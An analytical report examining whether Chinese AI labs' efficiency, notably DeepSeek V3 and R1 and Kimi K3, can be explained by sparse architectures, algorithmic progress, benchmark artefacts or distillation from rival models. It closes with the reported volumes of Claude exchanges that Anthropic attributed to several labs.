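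| How V3's compute is counted | FLOP | Predicted score | Residual against DeepSeek's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 55% | about 10 |
| Active parameters, multiplied by 7 for sparsity | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 47% | about 26 |
| Active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 31% | about 180 |

The table holds the regression's coefficients fixed, but recounting the sparse models would also change them somewhat. In particular, DeepSeek's average would rise, so V3 would stand out less from it.

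The factor of 7 in the middle row comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. It used about 3% of its experts for each token, a share similar to V3's. They also found that the advantage grows with the compute budget, so 7 may be too low for a run as large as V3's. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise finds that greater sparsity lowers the achievable loss at every budget.

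The residual should use the active parameter count, because that count determines the compute DeepSeek used. But comparing V3 with a curve fitted mostly to dense models puts the whole benefit of sparsity into the residual. Removing a published estimate of that benefit, as in the middle row, leaves a 26-fold gap, which about one model in 80 would reach if the spread followed a bell curve. That is unusual, but people picked out V3 because it did so well. Llama 2 70B, the best model of its period, has a residual of about 12 against Meta's average on the same coefficients, and because it is dense, its active and total parameter counts are the same.

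The scores may not be fully comparable either. The Hugging Face leaderboard lacked several of the largest models, so Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from another leaderboard, which includes developers' self-reported scores. If those tests tended to give the same model a higher score, they would inflate the residuals of large models.

Comparing two models that DeepSeek tested itself avoids part of this problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that, before any post-training, V3 scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.8%. After the correction for guessing, this gap corresponds to about 4.6 times the compute at the standard slope. V3 also used one-eleventh as much compute, so it was about 50 times as efficient as Llama. Dividing by 7 for sparsity leaves a factor of about 7. Better data, better training methods and distillation could all have contributed to it.

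The way the regression counts V3's compute also weakens one of its main findings, that compute drives the frontier. To check that their results didn't depend on LifeArchitect.ai's guesses, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, which left V3 as the best model. The score rose by 1.84 in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to V3, and they attribute 1.5 of that to compute. If V3's compute is calculated from its active parameters, with the same slope, compute accounts for only about 0.5, so the check gives the finding much less support.

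### A ceiling instead of an average

An accuser needs to show that a follower did better than other developers do with the same compute, including the good ones. Beating the average for its compute is not enough, because about half of all models do that, and most of them are unremarkable.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only 2% of finished models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones to fit an S-shaped curve that can rise with compute but never fall. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this threshold is 56.3% on MMLU-Pro.

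The ceiling is far above the average. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the regression predicts a corrected score of about 19% for a small developer in its last period, while the ceiling is about 51% after the same correction. Reaching the ceiling from the average would take nearly 90 times the compute. A developer could therefore have a residual of 50 against the average even if it did only what the best open-model developers had already done.

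Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the highest score because the maximum depends on luck and on how many models people trained, and is vulnerable to cheating. One modified version of a small Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test, and the next-best version of the same model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish the cause, but they point out that several developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or training aimed at the test.

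V3's score looks much less unusual when compared with the ceiling. If the ceiling rises with compute at the regression's slope of 0.79, it reaches about 61% at V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after the correction for guessing. A model at the ceiling would need about 5 times V3's compute to match its 73.2%. The models behind the ceiling are mostly dense, and the 7-fold advantage from sparsity is enough to account for the whole difference. This calculation is rough, because the ceiling's slope may differ from the average's, but it suggests that a very good developer using a sparse design could have produced V3's score without any unusual source of capability.

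The ceiling has also been fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of models above it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. It also held for most tasks when they tested 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising.

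Being above the ceiling doesn't prove that a model is a copy. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of architecture or training could raise the ceiling, and the first developer to use it would appear above the old one. A follower could also learn from a stronger model's output and stay below the ceiling, because some of the models used to set the ceiling may have done the same.

### Over-trained small models

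Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal under the loss formula, because a small model is cheaper to run. This takes more training compute than a larger model would need to reach the same loss. The corrected formula gives the excess for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| | Over-trained model | Balanced model |
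|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 0.65 trillion |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Predicted loss | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The small model needs 5.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Its developer deliberately spent more on training to save on running costs. An analyst who knew only the model's training compute would give it a residual of about 0.2 and might wrongly conclude that the developer was incompetent.

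The comparison group poses a larger danger. In the leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues list by base model, Llama 3 8B has the most modified versions in every period. A curve fitted to many such models will sit too low at their level of compute, so a follower whose model better balances parameters and training tokens will seem more efficient than it is. Including parameters and tokens separately in the regression would help, but only for models whose developers disclose both.

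### Saturated tests

When most models get nearly everything right, small differences in score correspond to large multiples of compute. At the slope of 0.79, going from 90% to 95% corresponds to almost 9 times the compute, while going from 50% to 55% corresponds to only 1.8 times. A few questions with wrong answer keys could produce the larger multiple.

The slope also shrinks on a saturated test, because extra compute no longer raises the score much. Zhang and colleagues found this on an older version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, where by the third period more compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Dividing by a slope close to zero can make the residual almost any size.

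The problem appears at different times for different skills. By the end of the period Zhang and colleagues studied, the ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model was 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. A follower with a small model could match the leader on the maths test and still be far behind on knowledge, so a residual from maths alone would be weak evidence of its general capability.

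Combining many tests reduces saturation, but converting the combined score to compute remains uncertain. Ho and colleagues related their combined capability score to training compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, with one training recipe per generation. The score rose by 0.12 to 0.20 per unit of natural-log compute, depending on the generation. On their original scale, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97. That gap of 0.20 corresponds to 2.7 times the compute at the steepest slope and 5.3 times at the shallowest.

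### Extrapolating beyond the data

A curve can fit its data well and still give bad predictions for larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the loss formula to four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. A standard fitting program returns only one set of constants and doesn't indicate that others fit as well.

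V3 is far outside the range of the data used to fit the original loss formula. The largest models in that work had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens. Even a run that combined the two would have needed only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventieth of V3's compute. The loss tables above therefore show how the formula works, but they can't establish a residual for a model of V3's size.

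More small experiments help only if researchers run them carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and tried different settings for each size. With 4 combinations of settings they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They still advise against relying on exact predictions for much larger models, because small errors compound.

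The regression on benchmark scores has less of this problem for V3, since it includes models with both more and less compute. Newer models are harder to assess because they came out after the data ends. Kimi K3 came out 16 months later, and it is a reasoning model, a type that Mertens and colleagues excluded. Predicting its score would require a period effect for July 2026, which can't be estimated from their data. If shared methods improved threefold a year over those 16 months, the missing effect would be equivalent to having about 4 times the compute. If they improved tenfold a year, it would be equivalent to about 22 times. An analyst who left out the period effect would count that progress as part of K3's residual.

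## How much efficiency gains can explain

A follower usually trains its model later than the leader did, so it can use better methods and data and needs less compute for the same result. How much less depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 3 times a year, a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability, and at 60 times a year it needs a sixtieth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the rate at 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3 to 60.

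### Estimates from existing models

The standard estimate, published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. They fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's loss to its size, its training text and its date. Epoch AI's February 2026 review gives this estimate a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times. The data covers only pre-training, so the estimate excludes reasoning training and everything else developers now do afterwards.

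The formula also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, but the labs with the most compute often have better methods too, and a regression can't easily separate the two advantages. According to Epoch AI's review, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from methods in their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks. They wrote a model's capability as:

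capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the methods and data, and k is the gain in capability from extra compute, which averaged 0.168 across the three Llama generations. Fixing k at that average gave a value of b for each frontier model. b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on k. The value of k from the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 a year, and the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20.

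Two other estimates are closer to 3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete and got about 3.5 times a year. The 7.5-fold shared improvement that Mertens and colleagues found is also roughly 3.5 times a year, measured between the middles of their first and last periods.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because researchers sometimes compare figures that measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a threefold improvement per year, but in the cost of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that figure mostly reflects small models being distilled from improving large models, and so has little to do with training efficiency.

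Zhang and colleagues found a stable ceiling on most benchmarks, which fits poorly with very fast progress. If the compute needed for a given score had fallen tenfold in a year, the regression's slope of 0.79 implies that the ceiling on MMLU-Pro at 10²⁴ FLOP should have risen from about 51% to 70%, and many more new models would have exceeded the old ceiling. However, many of the newer models were modified versions of older ones, which may have hidden some of the progress. Mathematics was an exception to the stable ceiling, which also suggests that it is a mistake to assume one rate of progress for all skills.

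### Catch-up progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to match a capability other models already have. Such catch-up progress is closer to a follower's situation. The author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold in an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line. Scher guessed that it would fall 20-fold in the coming year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

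Each line is based on only a few models, and some of the slopes are absurdly steep. Epoch AI's review mentions one equal to a 30,000-fold improvement per year. Another comes from GPT-5 matching xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, a rate that would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement over a year.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the headline result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their developers had used a lot of compute inefficiently, which made later models look better. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah also thought the wide spread in slopes showed that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that the method couldn't support a precise number, but replied that even the low results were generally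 above 3.

Shah's other objections are harder to answer. Developers of later models are more likely to have prepared for the benchmarks, and more of their models reason at length. Scher counted reasoning as progress like any other and thought the cost of an answer was usually too small to matter. That view is reasonable if the concern is the spread of dangerous capabilities, but Shah has the better case when the goal is to estimate a residual, because leaving out the compute used at answer time inflates the residual.

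Their forecasts were still fairly close to each other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would do about as well with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in its index, which makes the forecasts hard to score.

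Scher also compared two efficient models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used a tenth of the compute and scored higher. Its ability to reason before answering explains part of that, but even the base models, which had no post-training, had very close scores. For this pair, the rate of efficiency gain was about 40 times a year.

Epoch AI reviewed most of this evidence, and its best guess is that efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The uncertainty also affects the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and found that the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other uncertain inputs combined.

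### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, though both models are transformers and don't look very different. Epoch AI's review gives two likely explanations: developers improved their data as well as their algorithms, and some improvements have a larger effect in larger training runs.

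*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how scale affects efficiency gains. The standard estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known changes from that period, such as better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

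Much larger gains appeared when they compared designs at different scales. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets:

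| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,400-fold |

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended the better balance between model size and training text in 2022. Earlier advice had favoured larger models over more text, which reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones. The transformer and the better balance together account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is 2.1 times a year, somewhat below the standard estimate. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used tens of thousands of times less compute than the 2023 budgets.

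Efficiency gains that grow with scale favour labs with more compute. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold it would have gained from Moore's law in ten years. A follower that knows everything the leader knows, but trains at a tenth of the scale, may also get a smaller multiple from the same ideas. A rate measured on the largest models would then overstate the progress the follower should have made and understate its residual.

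The historical rate may also be a poor guide to recent models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if developers kept scaling up sparse transformers without any new ideas, their efficiency would still rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of a dense transformer. Leaders and followers in 2026 all use transformers and know how to balance model size against the amount of training text, so the two biggest gains in the historical record can't explain a difference between them. The explanation has to come from more recent advances, which researchers have measured least well.

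### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and is seven months behind, the average lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. It has matched the model that the leader had seven months ago, and the leader had less compute then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Over seven months, that is:

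5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

The leader's old model therefore used 1/2.6 of the leader's present compute, and the follower's model used 1/10. The follower has matched the old model with 10 ÷ 2.6, or 3.9, times less compute. It also had seven more months of algorithmic progress to draw on:

residual = 3.9 ÷ (yearly rate)^(7/12)

| Yearly rate of progress | Source of the rate | Progress in seven months | Residual |
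|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | The standard estimate from 2024 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | Scher's best guess | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| 60 | Scher's highest headline figure | 10.9 | 0.4 |

If efficiency triples each year, the follower is twice as efficient as progress alone would predict, so something else must explain the difference. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, progress alone explains the follower's efficiency. If it grows twentyfold, the follower has done worse than a typical developer would. The conclusion therefore depends on which published rate an analyst chooses. Estimates of the higher rates also include distilled models, so they can't be used to rule out distillation.

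The growth rate of the leader's compute makes less difference. The older rate of 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues use gives the follower a 4.4-fold compute disadvantage against the old model and a residual of 1.1 at tenfold progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending as growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. Those rates would make the disadvantage 4.5-fold and 5.3-fold respectively, but company spending also covers research and serving customers.

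The length of the lag matters much more. If the follower is only four months behind, as in Epoch AI's more favorable measurement of open models, the residual at tenfold progress rises from 1.0 to 2.7. If it is ten months behind, as on some private benchmarks, the residual is 0.4, and even threefold progress leaves almost nothing to explain.

The same assumptions also predict how far behind an ordinary developer with a tenth of the compute should be:

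lag in years = log(10) ÷ log(5 × yearly rate)

With a tenfold compute disadvantage, a follower's predicted lag is ten months if methods become 3 times as efficient each year, seven months at 10 times and six months at 20. Epoch AI's 80% range, from 2 to 50 times, corresponds to lags of 12 down to 5 months. A seven-month lag is therefore about what this compute disadvantage should produce. Measured lags range from four months to ten, so a follower that was secretly twice as efficient as its peers would be hard to spot.

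A larger compute disadvantage would be much harder to explain, because the residual grows in direct proportion to it. Kimi K3's closed rivals may have used up to 100 times its training compute, according to the estimates. With a gap that large and a seven-month lag, the residual would be about 10 at tenfold progress and nearly 7 at twentyfold.

DeepSeek's R1 can be compared with one particular older model, so there is no growth in the leader's compute to subtract. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The whole tenfold difference therefore needs explaining. DeepSeek released V3, the base of R1, about seven months after GPT-4o. Progress at 10 times a year would leave a residual of 2.6, and progress at 20 times a year would leave 1.7. If o1 took half as much compute as Epoch AI guessed, those figures fall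 to 1.3 and 0.9.

### What DeepSeek's methods saved

A yearly rate averages over many separate improvements. DeepSeek has described several of its own in detail, and they save different things.

Sparse experts have the largest measured effect on training compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain, taken from earlier studies, and Byrnes suggests threefold for V3's more refined version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that both are too low. It cites estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, from Tian and colleagues, and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, from another study. The two studies give different sizes for the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

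A sevenfold gain from sparse experts would more than cover the 3.9-fold disadvantage in the example, but only if the leader's old model was dense. If the leader also used sparse experts, they explain none of the difference. Developers of closed models rarely disclose whether their models are sparse, so sparse experts could account for all of a residual or none of it.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory. A model generating text stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and in long texts this store can fill a chip's memory. A 2019 method shrank the store but made models worse. DeepSeek's method compresses the store and avoids most of the loss in quality. This makes long texts practical and generation cheaper, which also helps with reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks innovations of this kind are probably very important but couldn't find a figure for their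 effect. They barely change the standard count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so they probably explain little of a residual in training compute.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves time and money by making operations faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. The gain therefore appears when comparing two models' dollar costs but not when comparing their FLOP. DeepSeek seems to have used the extra speed to offset the heavy traffic between V3's chips. The gain can't be repeated for long because, as Byrnes points out, nobody can store a number in less than one bit.

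Better data may matter more than any of these. To test this, Dwarkesh Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025 (*pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026). They trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is only a third of the product of the two separate gains.

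At 1.57 times a year, seven months of progress would improve efficiency only 1.3-fold, and the example would have a residual of 3. But the experiments probably miss much of the progress at the frontier. They left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and many changes to model design are useful mainly because they keep very large runs stable. The effect of data could also shrink with scale. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, but Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful once there was enough compute.

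Other evidence suggests that data matters a great deal. Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuning. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the same case for the field as a whole, but thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more again, with examples including DeepSeek's attention method and Muon, a newer optimizer.

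A follower can download the same public text as everyone else, but according to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on private data. If data drives most recent progress, a lab with little compute is probably also short of the most useful data, unless it can get something similar more cheaply.

### Scarcity and the spread of ideas

An efficiency gain helps a follower catch up only if the leader doesn't get the same gain. If both labs halve the compute they need, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. In its April 2026 essay on compute-poor labs, Epoch AI asked whether followers have any efficiency gains that leaders lack.

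The argument that scarcity makes labs inventive is plausible. A lab with few chips has to save compute, and it can risk an unusual design because a failed run costs it less. Leaders may prefer familiar recipes when each run is many times more expensive. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's compressed attention and GRPO as examples of its good research judgement. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the others the model wrote to the same question.

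Epoch AI still thinks leaders are more likely to innovate faster. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some ideas look useful only at a large scale. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. The leaders can also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

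The list of breakthroughs counts against the claim that scarcity gives followers an overall lead in efficiency. DeepSeek could still be unusually inventive, even if Chinese labs in general are not. But the list is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labs with the most compute also had many of the best researchers, and a small lab might have had the same ideas if it had had enough money to test them.

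Followers can also borrow the leaders' ideas, sometimes by hiring their staff. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some of them using several times less training compute. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, though Anthropic had plenty of compute. The academic team that imitated AlphaFold 2 used roughly half as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its model scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

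Mertens and colleagues think that technology spreads between labs more slowly than people often assume, because differences in efficiency between developers suggest that some methods remain proprietary. Economists have measured spillovers between companies in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect this size could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

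Even a follower that learned a new method instantly would have to train a model with it. If that took three months, and the leader's compute kept growing 5-fold a year while its methods improved 10-fold a year, the leader's effective compute would grow about 2.7-fold. Staff and ideas also move in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but many leave universities for the richest labs, and those labs read their rivals' papers. DeepSeek is open about its methods, so an American lab with ten times the compute can use them too.

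## How much distillation can explain

Distillation helps a follower much more than it helps the leader. Both labs can adopt a better optimizer or a more efficient form of attention, but only the follower can learn from a model stronger than its own. For this reason, Epoch AI finds distillation the most compelling of the explanations it considered for how labs with little compute keep up. The share of a residual that distillation could explain depends on how much compute a follower saves by learning from a teacher model and how much teacher output the Chinese labs obtained.

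### What a teacher's answer saves

Before a model can learn from the solution to a hard problem, its developer has to get one. The developer can pay an expert to write it, or have the model attempt the problem until it succeeds. A stronger model may solve it at the first attempt, because its owner has already paid for the training that made this possible. The saving can be written as a ratio, like the residual:

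saving = compute needed without the teacher ÷ compute used with the teacher

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower's model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, and that each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. For each active parameter, the lab uses:

- without a teacher, 64 × 10,000 × 2 + 10,000 × 6 = 1,340,000 FLOP
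- with a teacher's solution, 10,000 × 6 = 60,000 FLOP

The saving is 22-fold, but it would be only 1.7-fold if the student could already solve the problem in half of its attempts. A teacher is therefore most useful for skills the student almost entirely lacks.

The follower can also reuse the answers it collects. A former Alibaba engineer, quoted anonymously by AsiaOne, called this the main attraction for teams short of compute, since an American model has to answer a difficult question only once. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them.

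If finding solutions to hard problems takes a tenth of a lab's training compute, a teacher that cuts that part 22-fold reduces the total by less than a tenth. Reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the FLOP used to train V3 and R1 together, so DeepSeek would have saved less than 1% even by copying OpenAI's answers and skipping that stage entirely. Distillation can explain a large residual in training compute only if it substitutes for pre-training, by making a small or briefly trained model as capable as one trained with several times the compute.

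### Results from distilled models

DeepSeek ran the clearest public distillation experiment when it released R1, fine-tuning smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, one pass through that text takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.02% of V3's training compute. Epoch AI gives the students' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of science questions. The last column below compares the students' GPQA scores with R1's after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing.

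| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Share of R1's GPQA score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 80% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

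The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA. The students' gains were equivalent to a several-fold increase in pre-training compute on GPQA and an increase of multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI sees that difference as a reason not to judge general ability by one benchmark. It would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of skills.

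Epoch AI notes that the student models had access to R1's token probabilities, which a customer of a closed model can't get. But DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, so a rival could do the same with text it had collected. The remaining difference is that DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's by default.

These savings also include the benefit of reasoning at length, which a model can learn without a teacher. DeepSeek's paper has a fairer comparison, in which the company trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA, all below the distilled student. After correcting for guessing, the seven-point gap on GPQA corresponds to about 3 times the compute, using the slope of 0.79 from the regression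 on MMLU-Pro. The other slopes from that regression give 2 to 7 times. The conversion is rough because the slopes come from a different test.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, Olmo 3 used a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed to Olmo 3.

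The sixfold saving also leaves out the compute used to generate the data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, says the team used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic text. For comparison, DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours, on different chips, for all of V3's training. The Olmo 3 team had moved much of the work from training to data generation. If a follower buys its text from a rival, none of that generation runs on the follower's own chips.

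Companies that distill their own models provide a third piece of evidence. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Their developers also had advantages that an outsider lacks, since a company can give the student its teacher's full output probabilities, or train both together on all the pre-training text, as Meta did with some Llama 4 models.

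Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but guesses, with low confidence, that it can't make up for a tenfold gap. The three cases measure different things (scores, tokens and parameters), and none is a controlled test of training a frontier model on a rival's output. If the saving is 3- to 6-fold, it would more than explain the 2.1-fold residual for the follower with a tenth of the compute, assuming threefold progress. It would explain only part of the tenfold residual that Kimi K3 would have if its closed rivals used 100 times its compute.

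### When a teacher stops helping

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied distillation more systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), training many pairs of teachers and students and fitting a formula for the student's loss. If a suitable teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training did at least as well. If the developer had to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training was generally the better use of compute.

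A follower that uses an American model as its teacher benefits because someone else has paid to train it. But the proportion saved depends on the size of the run. A student that has already trained extensively has less to gain from a teacher, so a saving measured on small models may shrink for a model like Kimi K3. The formula also describes students that learn from the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training. A follower that has only text generated by the teacher, and much less of it, may gain less.

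Busbridge and colleagues also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student if the difference in ability is too large. According to Interconnects, researchers training on generated text have also seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. A lab that collects billions of tokens from Claude still has to work out which of them to use and at what stage of training.

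### The amounts that Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It added Alibaba in a letter dated June 10, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the figures. Anthropic counted exchanges, each presumably a request and Claude's reply. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

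| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Lower figure as a multiple of the R1-to-Qwen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.4 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 9 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 33 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion | 72 |

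Alibaba's exchanges took place between April 22 and June 5, 2026, and averaged 640,000 a day. At that rate, Alibaba would exceed DeepSeek's total in under six hours.

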